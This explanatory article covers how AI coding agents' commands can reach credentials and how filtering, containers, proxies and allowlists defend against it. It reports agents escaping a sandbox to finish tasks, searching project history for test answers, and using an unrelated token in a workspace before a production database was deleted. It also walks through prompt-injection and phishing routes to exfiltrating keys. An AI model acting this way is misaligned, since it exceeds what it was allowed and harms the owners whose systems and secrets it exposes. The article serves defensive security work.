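# Keeping Credentials Away from the Commands an AI Agent Runs

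## How an agent's commands come to run beside its credentials

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, and the program carries it out and returns the result. The model then outputs another request or its answer. Developers use agents to find bugs, run tests and deploy software. Much of this work consists of writing commands for a shell, a program that carries out typed instructions.

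A credential is a key, token or password that lets its holder use a service. Engineers often call it a "secret". An agent needs one credential to reach the model, usually another to fetch and upload code, and sometimes several more for a cloud account or a database.

A command that a model writes can read any credential present where the command runs, so whoever steers the model can obtain that credential. They can steal it by copying it out and using it from another computer, or misuse it by leaving it in place and having the agent use the access it gives. A defence against theft may not prevent misuse. At first, engineers often put the agent and its keys in the same container. Later they tried removing keys from what commands inherit, moving the agent program elsewhere, and having a proxy outside the agent's environment add credentials to its requests.

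### One tool call from start to finish

When a developer asks a coding agent why a test is failing, the request goes to the harness, the program that calls the model, passes on the actions it requests and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note of the current folder and the user's message. It then sends the prompt to the model provider, normally with an Authorization header that carries a credential, so the harness holds at least one key before the model has done anything. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, a request to run a command, edit a file or use a service.

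A tool call is text, and nothing runs until the harness acts on it. In Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the documentation for a tool that gives Claude models a shell, the model's reply contains a block with the tool's name and a command, such as `pytest`, which runs a Python project's tests. The harness writes the command to a bash process (bash is the usual Linux shell) that it started earlier and keeps alive between calls, so the working directory and any variables carry over from one command to the next. Bash starts pytest as a new process, which loads and executes the project's test files. The harness returns their output, including errors, to the model as the tool result.

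Most checks on the text of a command would allow `pytest`, which then runs the project's own code: tests that strangers contributed, libraries that those tests load, and perhaps a file the model has just written. Anthropic offers developers a sample check that admits only a short list of commands, but describes it as "a tripwire for obvious mistakes, not an enforcement boundary". It says the real control is to run the whole session inside a container or a virtual machine. OpenAI's *Local shell* gives a little looser advice, which is to sandbox the execution or put strict allow and deny lists in front of the shell, though a list that allows the test suite does not limit what the tests do.

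A harness can also ask the user for approval before running each command. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved roughly 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them.

A command's output can carry a credential into places where it lasts. Codex appends the output of each tool call to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again with the next request. If a failing test prints a database password in its error message, Codex sends the password to the model provider with every later request until the harness shortens the conversation. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists other places where copies accumulate, including logs, memory stores and model-generated code. Anthropic advises developers to redact credentials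 from output before the model receives it.

### What a command inherits

An environment variable is a named text value that a process holds, such as a user name, a language setting or an API key. According to the Linux manual page *environ(7)*, a child process inherits a copy of its parent's environment. So if a developer starts the harness with the model API key in a variable, bash gets a copy of the key, pytest gets a copy from bash, and so does any program that a test starts. This happens by default, and to prevent it, the author of the harness has to start bash with a different set of variables.

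Anthropic's sample code for the bash tool leaves the default in place. It starts bash without specifying an environment, so Python passes on its own. The sample also connects to the model without naming a key, so Anthropic's library looks for one in an environment variable. If a developer runs both parts in one program, with the key in that variable, the test suite can read the key. The sample is a minimal illustration, and Anthropic tells developers to isolate the session. But if the harness runs in the same container as the shell, the shell still inherits all of the harness's environment variables.

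Giving bash a cleaned copy of its environment leaves the original in the harness, where another process on Linux can often read it. Linux presents each process's environment as a file, described in the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* (2026). The file contains the variables as they were when the program started. If a harness reads its key and then deletes the variable, the key usually remains in the file.

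The Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)* describes the check that decides whether one process may open another's file. The user and group IDs of the two processes must match. The target must be "dumpable", an attribute that ordinary programs have unless they switch it off. The reader must also have every capability, Linux's term for a special power, that the target has. A process with the capability for debugging others can bypass these conditions. A shell that the harness started under its own user account usually meets them without that capability, because it inherits its IDs and capabilities from the harness.

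Many Linux systems include a security module, Yama, that restricts this sort of access between one user's processes. The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* page explains that an attacker who has taken over one program, such as a chat client, could otherwise attach to the user's other programs as a debugger does and extract more credentials from them. Under Yama's default setting, a process without the debugging capability may normally attach only to its own descendants. The shell is a descendant of the harness, so it may not attach to the harness and search its memory. But reading the environment file belongs to a milder class of access that Yama does not restrict, so Yama does not protect the harness's variables from the agent's commands.

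### What a container separates

A sandbox is the restricted environment where tool calls run. It may be a single process with limits on what it can access, or a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Very often it is a container, a set of processes that have their own view of files, processes and the network but share the host's kernel.

Linux builds containers out of namespaces. The Linux man page *namespaces(7)* defines a namespace as a wrapper around a system-wide resource that makes the processes inside it appear to have their own instance. When a process changes the resource, only processes in the same namespace see the change. The eight kinds of namespace cover, among other things, mount points (which determine what files a process sees), process IDs, user IDs, and network devices and ports.

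A container protects the host from the processes inside it, and protects containers from each other, but it does not by itself isolate processes within the same container. Those processes see the same files and process list, can connect to each other's network ports, and in many container images all run as one user, often root. If the harness runs in the same container as the test suite and keeps its key in a variable, the test suite can reach that key in the same ways it could on a laptop.

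Anthropic's deployment guide for Claude Code points to a different weakness. Containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let code escape. Where stronger isolation is worth the trade-offs, the guide suggests a virtual machine or gVisor, a layer that handles most requests meant for the kernel. Either one makes it harder for code to get out of the sandbox but does little to protect a credential that is already inside. Claude Code itself runs inside the boundary in all the set-ups that the guide compares, which is a good reason to follow the guide's separate advice to keep credentials outside and let a proxy there add them to requests.

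Designers can also separate processes within a container, since two processes can share some namespaces and not others. Commands could work on the same files as the harness but have their own process-ID namespace and a matching process listing that doesn't include the harness.

Hiding the harness does not protect credentials stored in the project's files, though. The agent has to work on the project, so the developer gives the sandbox the project folder, which often contains a settings file with passwords. Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a code directory can expose credentials, and suggests copying only the source files the agent needs into the sandbox.

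### Where the credentials sit

The usual credentials on a developer's machine or in an agent's container are these.

| Credential | What it opens | Where it usually sits |
|---|---|---|
| Model API key | The model provider's service, at the owner's expense | Environment variable or settings file of the harness |
| Code-host token | Repositories on a service such as GitHub | Environment variable, or a file in which git, the version-control program, saves logins |
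| Cloud keys | Servers, storage and databases in a cloud account | File in the home folder (`~/.aws/credentials` for Amazon's cloud) or environment variables |
| Database password | The records in a database | Environment variable, or a settings file in the project folder |
| SSH private key | Remote machines and code hosts | File in the home folder, or the memory of a helper program that others reach through a socket |
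| A cloud machine's own identity | Whatever the cloud account permits that machine to do | Metadata service, at a fixed network address |

A socket is a connection point through which one program talks to another. Cloud providers run the metadata service at an address that each rented machine can reach, and a program on the machine can request a temporary token for the machine's own account from it. The token doesn't have to be stored in a variable or file beforehand, so a search of the container for stored secrets can find nothing even though any command that can reach the address can get a working credential.

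In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested whether code in their company's sandbox could find a key by searching much the same places. Corvic AI makes a credential vault, a store outside the sandbox that releases credentials only to trusted programs. They examined the names and values of the environment variables, the process environment file, twelve well-known credential paths, the folders where platforms mount secrets, and the metadata addresses of Amazon's and Google's clouds. An engineer who wants to clear a sandbox of credentials has to consider all of these, because cleaning up the variables doesn't change the files or the metadata service.

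API keys and access tokens generally work for whoever holds them, and engineers call such credentials bearer tokens. A program puts the token's text in its request. The service looks up the account the token belongs to and does what the request asks if that account has permission. The service can't determine from the token whether the request came from the harness, a test script or a stranger's laptop, because all three can send the same characters. Copying a token leaves the original in place, so the owner sees nothing missing. In the last stage of an attack, as Kenney and colleagues describe it, a long-lived token keeps working outside the agent, the session and the company's own controls.

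Bearer tokens have a precedent in the capability, which *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines as an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter's right to some object in a computer system. That ticket was useful inside the system, but a bearer token for a web service works from almost anywhere on the internet unless the service restricts where requests may come from. Apart from any such restriction, the damage from a stolen token depends on how soon it expires, whether its owner notices and revokes it, and its scope, meaning the actions and resources for which it is valid.

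### Who or what might steer the commands

An attacker can steer the model without breaking into the harness, because a model takes in instructions and data together as text. In a prompt injection, the attacker writes data that reads like instructions, and the model follows them as if they were legitimate. Anthropic gives the example of a code repository whose README, the file that introduces a project, contains unusual instructions that Claude Code might incorporate into its actions.

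Anthropic distinguishes three sources of harm: user misuse, model misbehaviour and outside attackers. User misuse means directing the agent to do damage, out of malice or carelessness, for instance by having it run a destructive command the user doesn't understand. Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. It thinks more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Outside attackers get in through tools, files or the network, using prompt injection or conventional attacks on the software around the model.

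Real cases do not always fit one category. In February 2026, during an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher phished a colleague into launching Claude Code with a prompt the researcher had written. The prompt read like routine set-up work, but one step had Claude read the user's Amazon credentials file and send the contents to an outside address. Sending data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration, and Claude did it in 24 of 25 runs of the prompt. Although the attacker was an outsider to the agent, the instructions came from the legitimate user.

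That result looks much worse than another figure from Anthropic, but the two measure different things. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, since superseded, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Anthropic's defences in the model rely on what the user intends, so they have nothing unusual to detect when the user supplied the request. The low benchmark figure is therefore decent evidence about the attacks in the benchmark, but poor evidence about what happens when a developer pastes in a stranger's prompt.

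Where the credentials are kept matters in all these cases, whoever is to blame. Anthropic therefore argues for securing the environment before working on the model, because if a credential never enters the sandbox, no careless user, inventive model or attacker can exfiltrate it from there. This argument holds for theft, but it doesn't cover harmful requests that the agent makes with access it is supposed to have.

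### Older ideas that apply

Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles for protection bear directly on agents. Least privilege means that a program should run with only the privileges its job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. A test suite, for example, seldom needs the model API key. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, and Saltzer and Schroeder say this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. A service that accepts bearer tokens may check every request, but it identifies the token, not the program that sent it.

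Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the language, and Tymshare had given it permission to write to files in its own directory so that it could save them. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When one user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. According to UT Austin's lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, the compiler had two sources of authority, the user's and its own. The operating system's check did not distinguish between them. An agent is in much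 the same position when it uses its owner's credentials to follow an instruction from a web page. An attacker can misuse those credentials through the agent without ever seeing them, just as the Tymshare user never had to obtain the compiler's privileges.

Privilege separation, the remedy that *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) develops for system services, splits a program into parts that run with different levels of privilege, so that a programming error in the unprivileged part gives an attacker much less access. Provos and colleagues applied it to OpenSSH, the standard software for logging in to remote machines. One process handles the data that arrives from the network. According to OpenSSH's notes, until the user has logged in, this process runs under a special account and has access only to an empty folder in the file system. A separate privileged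 process performs the operations that need root and decides whether the login has succeeded. Provos and colleagues report that the split prevents known vulnerabilities in earlier versions, including some discovered after they built it. In an agent, the harness would be the privileged part and the shell the unprivileged one. A shell that inherits the harness's variables and runs under the same account is not separate in this sense.

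OpenSSH also includes ssh-agent (unrelated to AI agents), a program that holds a user's private SSH keys in memory and lets other programs use them without reading them. Logging in with a key requires a signature, which the remote machine checks against the matching public key, so the private key never has to be sent. When git needs to log in, for example, the SSH program it runs connects to ssh-agent's socket, sends the data to be signed and receives the signature. The socket accepts no request for the private key itself.

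A command under the same user account might still try to read the key from ssh-agent's memory. The Linux kernel documentation cites ssh-agent as an example of a program that switches off its "dumpable" attribute to stop this. The kernel then blocks processes without the debugging capability from attaching to ssh-agent or reading its starting environment. This protects only the copy in memory, so a command can still read the key from an unencrypted file in the home folder if there is one.

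Any command that can reach the ssh-agent socket can request signatures, so it can log in to every machine that the key opens for as long as the socket is available. Users can have ssh-agent ask for confirmation each time it signs with a key. An AI agent's user would then face a stream of approval prompts again, and Claude Code users approved about 93% of theirs.

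## One container for the agent and its keys, 2023 to early 2026

Anthropic sells a hosted service, Claude Managed Agents, that runs long tasks for customers. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the first design, in which one container held the credentials along with every part of an agent: the harness, the sandbox where Claude's commands ran, and the session, a log of everything that had happened.

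Putting the harness in the same container as the project's files was easier to build. The harness can then edit files directly through system calls. If the files are in another container, it has to send requests over a network, and engineers have to design those requests, decide who may send them and handle the ones that get no response. Anthropic counts the direct file edits and not having to design a boundary between containers as benefits. It also says it gave its earlier models a single environment because they couldn't reason about several and decide where to send each piece of work.

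Developers also commonly kept keys in environment variables, which conventional security advice favours because they keep secrets off the disk. According to *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, by an NVIDIA team that tests AI systems by attacking them, this is reasonable when only the owner's code runs in the container. But an agent's container also runs whatever code the model writes and whatever that code downloads.

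Many of the design's problems were unrelated to security. If a container failed, Anthropic lost the session. If one stopped responding, engineers could see only a stream of events, in which a bug in the harness looked the same as a network fault or a dead container. To learn more, they had to open a shell inside the container, which often held a customer's data, and this in effect ruled out debugging. Every session also had to wait for its container to start and copy the project's code before the model could respond, even if the session never ran a command. By April 2026 Anthropic had moved the harness out of the container, both to fix these problems and to protect the tokens.

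### How a key leaves the container

Anthropic explains that when credentials were in the same container as generated code, a prompt injection "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment". Stealing the credentials takes four steps, each of which closely resembles something agents do in their normal work.

First, the attacker's text reaches the model, perhaps in a README, a web page or a bug report. Sometimes the attacker can type it to the agent directly. The most common failure NVIDIA's team found in six months of testing was a lack of control over who could talk to an agent. Several agents each held an individual employee's credentials but answered any authorised user of the internal network.

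The model then runs a command that may look harmless. Coding agents often install libraries, and a library can run its own code during installation. NVIDIA's team still finds this kind of misdirection extremely effective. Some developers have a second model check each command, but the checker has to accept test runs and installations for the agent to be useful, so it tends to let these through.

Next, the command reads its environment variables. In a shared container, it can do this without breaking into anything, because bash received the harness's variables when it started and a standard command prints them all. NVIDIA's team also found tokens in `.env` files (text files of settings that a project loads as variables), in the shell's command history, and in files where command-line tools save logins.

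Finally, the value has to get out, and code with open network access can send it anywhere. Blocking the network slowed NVIDIA's team and made its attacks less reliable, but the team still got keys out through the chat. Over several messages, it led agents through ordinary-looking tasks that produced errors, until the agents revealed the keys while tracking down the cause. In Anthropic's first design, a key that a command printed would also have gone into the session log.

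Some attacks run code without involving the model, so training the model to refuse can't prevent them. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a repository contained a settings file with a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point. Claude Code read the file during start-up and ran the hook before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait to read project settings until the user accepts.

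Malware in an installed package also needs no help from the model, since it runs with the same access as the agent's other commands. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, analysed the Shai-Hulud series of attacks, which spread through software packages. The malware searches for more than 80 environment variables and more than 130 file paths, including the usual places for cloud and SSH keys. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes an attack in August 2025 in which a script checked whether the victim had a coding agent installed and, if so, prompted it to search the machine and list files that might contain secrets. The script already had access to the machine, but using the agent meant the attackers did not have to write a good search themselves.

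### What the thief gains

An agent that follows injected instructions is still hard for an attacker to use, because it has another task to do, its user may be watching, and it may refuse at any point. When NVIDIA's team had to work entirely through the agent, the team spent effort on keeping it on course, getting around filters on its output and restarting sessions after refusals.

An attacker who stole the tokens from the shared container could avoid most of that trouble. They could, in Anthropic's words, "spawn fresh, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them". The attacker would write the instructions for these sessions from the start, with no user there to interrupt. Narrowing the tokens' scope would reduce the damage, but Anthropic points out that this relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token.

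The other keys in the container may be worth more to a thief than the agent's own. SRLabs, a security consultancy, found such weaknesses in a client's AI application. It notes that these applications collect access to documents, calendars and identity systems for legitimate reasons, so a single dump of the variables can open systems well beyond the application. The thief may also have plenty of time to use the keys. Sonar cites a 2025 Verizon report in which organisations took a median of 94 days to deal with a secret leaked in a public repository.

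An attacker can also do harm without taking a key. In 2025, according to Fortune (2025), a hacker compromised the official extension for Amazon's coding assistant, Q, and planted a prompt directing Q to wipe users' files and disrupt their Amazon cloud infrastructure. To disrupt the infrastructure, Q would have used whatever cloud access the user already had, so the hacker would not have needed to see a credential.

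### Leaks with nobody attacking

In November 2026, *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) described a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it dumped all of the computer's environment variables and leaked live passwords. The report also described an assistant that repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions and admitted to leaking production passwords and tokens for an HR system.

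An assistant's admission is weak evidence of what it did, since a model can produce a plausible confession to almost anything. But the behaviour is easy to explain, because the simplest way for an agent to get one setting is often to print all of them, and the harness then sends the whole output to the model.

Kevin Roleke, a developer, measured how often this happens. He filled six software projects with realistic fake secrets, put them in containers, and placed a proxy between the coding agents and their model providers to record every outgoing message. The first prompt asked the agent to look around the code and help set it up. Every agent sent at least one secret to its provider, in every project and on every run. The secrets went to model providers, not attackers. Agents are also especially likely to open configuration files when asked to configure a project, so the result can't be used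 as a rate for coding work in general. But it shows that agents send secrets out of the container during work that any new member of a team might ask for.

Once a key is in the model's context, the agent can copy it elsewhere. Knostic, a security company, reports that while its chief executive, Gadi Evron, was working with Claude Code in an isolated test environment, the agent wrote his key for Google's Gemini models into a test file and uploaded the file to a branch of the project. The isolation didn't prevent this because the key was inside the environment and the agent had permission to upload.

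The harness can leak keys too. Claude Code lets users answer an approval prompt with "Don't ask again", and it records that choice in a settings file on the developer's machine. If the approved command contains a password, the password can end up in the file, which developers then publish with the rest of the project. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public repositories. Apiiro found another 1,160 in the repositories' history, in settings files that teams share, and in saved transcripts of conversations with agents.

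Agents' contribution to leaks is harder to measure, because people also leak secrets without them. GitGuardian, which scans public code for secrets, counted 28.6 million new ones on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Leaked secrets appeared in 3.2% of commits (saved sets of changes) made with Claude Code's help, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. GitGuardian cautions against blaming the tool for the whole gap. People who build software with an AI agent may, for instance, handle more API keys.

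An agent may also look for a key that nobody meant it to have. Dan Kaplan of Aembit, another security vendor, retells the case of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential error during a routine task in a test environment. It searched its workspace for a working key and found an API token in a file unrelated to the task. The episode ended with the deletion of a production database. No credential had left the company, so a defence against exfiltration would not have helped. Keeping the token out of the agent's workspace would have prevented the deletion.

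### An audit of nine agents at a healthcare company

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) reports an audit of nine agents in production at a healthcare technology company. The company built them with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that keeps credentials in configuration files and gives agents unrestricted use of a shell. Each agent ran its commands in the same virtual machine that held its program and keys. Anthropic's arrangement had been similar, but used a container instead of a virtual machine.

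On 11 March 2026 an auditing agent with login access to all nine machines searched them for exposed secrets. It rated four findings as high in severity:

| Machine | High-severity finding |
|---|---|
| Galadriel | 12 API keys in `.bashrc`, a file of commands that bash runs when a user opens a shell |
| Galadriel | Configuration file with all of the agent's stored credentials, readable by every account on the machine |
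| Boromir | Configuration file readable by every account |
| Gandalf | Key for Amazon's model service in `.bashrc` |

The 12 keys on Galadriel included a GitHub token and credentials for Amazon's model service. The audit also found `.env` files, some containing tokens, in the workspaces of Gandalf and Boromir, and rated these medium. The company fixed the four serious problems the same day by removing the keys from the start-up files and making the configuration files readable only by their owner. It had not yet dealt with the workspace files when Maiti wrote.

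Six of the nine machines had no finding rated above low, but the audit treated a credential file as secure if only its owner could read it. That restriction keeps out other accounts on the machine. It doesn't stop a command that the agent runs under its own account, because Linux treats that command as the file's owner. Maiti's own comparison of the company's machine images lists owner-only `.env` files as where the hardened machines stored their credentials. The six machines therefore probably still held keys that their agents' commands could read.

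The repairs have a similar weakness. The company backed up the start-up files before removing the keys from them, so any backups left on the machines still contained the keys. Maiti does not mention replacing the keys.

Maiti reports no theft, and the audit covers a single company. It is still useful because the company had been trying to secure its machines. It had released a hardened machine image in February, with tighter permissions on credential files, and another two days before the audit. Maiti planned next to take the keys away from the agents altogether and have a proxy attach them. Maiti also concedes that the auditing agent, which had access to every machine, had become the most valuable target in the fleet.

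### Whether a well-trained model is protection enough

A developer might accept all this and still leave the keys in place, trusting a good model not to disclose them. The case for this is stronger than it used to be, because models have become better at resisting attacks. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 rarely succeeded on Gray Swan's benchmark, and in June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. Digital Applied (2026) cites coding results from Anthropic's June safety report. In a test that allowed 200 attempts per scenario, adaptive attacks, in which the attacker learns from each failure, succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, down from 2.09% against Opus 4.8.

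The same model can be much more vulnerable to attack in a different setting. VentureBeat compared two results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attacks failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. A developer who gives the agent a browser can't rely on the coding result to judge the risk.

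If each attempt independently has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.1%, roughly the single-attempt rate for Opus 4.7, that chance is 9.5% after 100 attempts, 50% after about 700 and 63% after 1,000.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate the success rate of repeated attempts. For the graphical interface, where *p* was 17.8%, it predicts a success rate above 99% after 24 attempts, but the measured rate was only 78.6% after 200. Presumably, attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others. The measured 5–6% for Opus 4.7 after 100 attempts is also below the predicted 9.5%. Rounding could explain that difference, since a true single-attempt rate of 0.055% would produce about 5.4%.

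A low success rate may be enough for an attacker who doesn't care whose key they steal. Suppose 10,000 agents each read a poisoned README once, and each has a 0.1% chance of following it. The expected number of successes is 10, whether or not the attempts are independent. The risk to any one agent's owner is small, but the attacker only has to plant the text once and wait.

A low rate on a benchmark doesn't carry over to text that the harness presents to the model as instructions, either. Codex and Claude Code look for instruction files in the folder where they start, and treat them as rules for the job. In October 2026 the firm Forever Security reported finding one, named AGENTS.md, in a customer's Downloads folder. It read like ordinary engineering guidelines, except for a step near the end that would have installed a malicious package. Forever's monitoring blocked the installation. Codex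 ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts in Forever's own tests, according to VPNLab.io's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026). About half of Forever's customers start coding agents in Downloads, where browsers save files by default.

The instructions came with even more authority in Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, where Claude Code sent out an employee's Amazon credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The researcher had emailed the employee a prompt ready to paste, with an ordinary request to run it. Because all 25 runs used the same prompt, the result is strong evidence about that prompt but much weaker evidence about phishing in general, and it doesn't show how many employees would have fallen for the email.

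Still, better training alone probably would not have stopped it, since the instruction came from the user. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. Developers sometimes need to move credentials between machines, and the prompt made this look like one of those times. A model that refused every request to send a credentials file anywhere would also refuse the legitimate ones.

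Other checks that rely on a model also miss some unwanted actions. Claude Code's auto mode, which approves safer actions without asking the user, catches about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. NVIDIA's team most often met a simpler defence, a standing instruction telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, and routinely got past it. The team recommends recent models because they are harder to manipulate, but reports that an attacker with enough time and skill can subvert nearly all of them.

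The phishing prompt was still dangerous after the exercise. Staff shared it on Anthropic's internal Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added a marker string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

Anthropic concludes that only controls in the environment could have stopped the theft. Network controls could have blocked the outgoing request whatever the user intended, and file system limits could have kept Claude from reading the credentials folder. A developer who keeps keys in the agent's container can still add network controls, but gives up the protection of file system limits for every key stored there.

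## Filtering what a command inherits, 2025 to 2026

Credential filtering means removing credentials from what a tool call's process inherits or can read. For example, a developer who keeps an agent and its keys in one container can have the harness start the shell without the environment variables that hold the keys. Filtering needs little code and no second container, but it leaves the harness's own copies of the credentials in place.

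### The steps in order

OpenAI's Codex has a filter called `shell_environment_policy`. The same filter appears in agcodex, an open-source project derived from Codex, and in agcodex's *exec_env.rs* it takes fewer than 60 lines of code. To run a command, the harness goes through these steps:

1. Read the harness's own environment variables.
2. Choose a baseline. `all` keeps every variable and `none` keeps nothing. `core` keeps up to nine that programs commonly need, such as `PATH` (where to look for programs) and `HOME` (the user's home folder).
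3. Remove every variable whose name contains KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, in capital or small letters, unless this step is switched off.
4. Remove names that match the user's own exclusions. An exclusion can be a pattern, so `AWS_*` covers every name that begins with `AWS_`.
5. Add any fixed values from the configuration file.
6. If the user has supplied an allowlist, remove every variable whose name doesn't match it.
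7. Clear the new process's environment, give it the variables that remain, and start it.

Without the clearing in step 7, the process would inherit the harness's full set anyway.

Steps 5 and 6 are easy to reverse. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy*, an April 2026 guide from an independent reference site on Codex, puts the allowlist first, so that fixed values always survive. By September 2026 OpenAI's documentation warned that the allowlist can still remove them, which agrees with agcodex's code. The order matters in an example from OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, which starts from `none`, sets `PATH` and a variable called `MY_FLAG`, and allows only `PATH` and `HOME`. Under the seven steps, the command starts with only `PATH`, because the allowlist removes `MY_FLAG` and can't restore `HOME`, which the baseline left out.

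The shell can also restore variables that the filter removed. A login shell runs the user's start-up files before running a command, and those files often set credentials. Codex allows login shells by default, and Vaughan recommends turning them off. The healthcare company's audit in March 2026 found API keys in start-up files on two of its nine machines. Codex also saves a snapshot of the shell's variables so that later commands can reuse them. Vaughan (2026) reports in *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* that this snapshot did not go through the filter.

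### Codex's defaults

When OpenAI added the policy in May 2025, Codex used the core baseline and removed names containing KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. The documentation explained that this was to avoid leaking credentials. The defaults have since become looser:

| Date | Default baseline | KEY, SECRET and TOKEN filter |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Core set | On |
| August 2025 | All variables | On |
| May 2026 | All variables | On |
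| September 2026 | All variables | Off |

Bolin (2025) made the August change to the baseline and wrote in the accompanying note that using the core set by default had been "too clever". Bolin argued that users can choose for themselves which variables to give Codex when they start it. This protects better than a filter, because a credential left out at that point never enters the harness's environment either. But the developer has to know that commands inherit variables and remember this every time, and a default mostly affects people who haven't thought about the question.

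The second change is easy to miss because setting `ignore_default_excludes` to `true` turns the filter off. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* gave the default as `false` in May 2026, and in July Vaughan still told readers that Codex applied the filter automatically. By September, *示例配置*, the Chinese edition of the same page, gave the default as `true`. The page doesn't explain the change, and the program may have changed before its documentation did. A developer who wants the filter should therefore explicitly set `ignore_default_excludes` to `false`.

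With the September defaults unchanged, `pytest` inherits the developer's GitHub token, as it would from a harness with no filter. OpenAI recommends a stricter setup in *Advanced Configuration*, starting from `none` or `core` and adding what the task needs.

Other defaults in Codex reduce this risk. In the mode that lets commands write to the project, for example, Codex blocks their network access unless the user allows it. A command that reads a token therefore can't simply send it to an outside server, though it can still print it into the conversation.

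### One set of variables through three filters

The table below shows what a command would inherit if a developer started the harness with the nine variables listed. It covers Codex with the `all` baseline and the name filter turned on, and Codex with the core baseline. The last column uses the allowlist from Bernstein, a program that launches coding agents, when it launches Claude Code. That allowlist has 35 standard names plus the keys each agent needs.

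| Variable | What it contains | Name filter | Core set | Bernstein's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `PATH` | Folders that contain programs | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | Token for the code host | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` | Secret half of an Amazon cloud key | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| `DATABASE_URL` | Database address, often with a password in it | Kept | Removed | Removed |
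| `PGPASSWORD` | Password for a PostgreSQL database | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| `TOKENIZERS_PARALLELISM` | True or false, a setting for a text-processing library | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` | Location of ssh-agent's socket | Kept | Removed | Kept |
| `HTTPS_PROXY` | Address of a company's web proxy | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` | Key for Claude models | Removed | Removed | Kept |

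The name filter catches the GitHub token and the Amazon key but lets both database passwords through, because neither `DATABASE_URL` nor `PGPASSWORD` contains any of the three words. Checking values as well would catch keys with a recognisable format, but a database password can be almost any text.

Filters that match "TOKEN" remove `TOKENIZERS_PARALLELISM` because its name begins with that string. This does little harm, since the library falls back on its own default. The allowlists also remove the variable, because it isn't on them.

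`SSH_AUTH_SOCK` is a harder case because its value isn't secret, so the name filter doesn't need to remove it. But a command can use it to reach ssh-agent and log in to the user's servers with keys the command can't read. Bernstein deliberately passes it on, among the variables git needs to fetch and upload code. Even when the filter prevents theft, a command that inherits this variable can still misuse the keys.

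Some companies include a user name and password in their proxy address. Removing the address keeps these from a command, but the command may then be unable to download anything on those companies' networks. According to Bernstein's documentation, people behind a company proxy have to add the proxy variables themselves.

Bernstein keeps the Anthropic key because it is starting the harness, Claude Code, which may need the key to reach its model. The shell that Claude Code starts then inherits the key unless Claude Code filters it out, so an allowlist applied when the agent starts can't replace one applied to each command.

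### Forbidden names or permitted names

A denylist removes names that look dangerous, while an allowlist passes only names known to be needed. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper on protection recommends basing access on permission rather than exclusion, a principle it calls fail-safe defaults. Mistakes in an allowlist are easier to notice because they usually block something legitimate and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a denylist lets something through and may go unnoticed for years.

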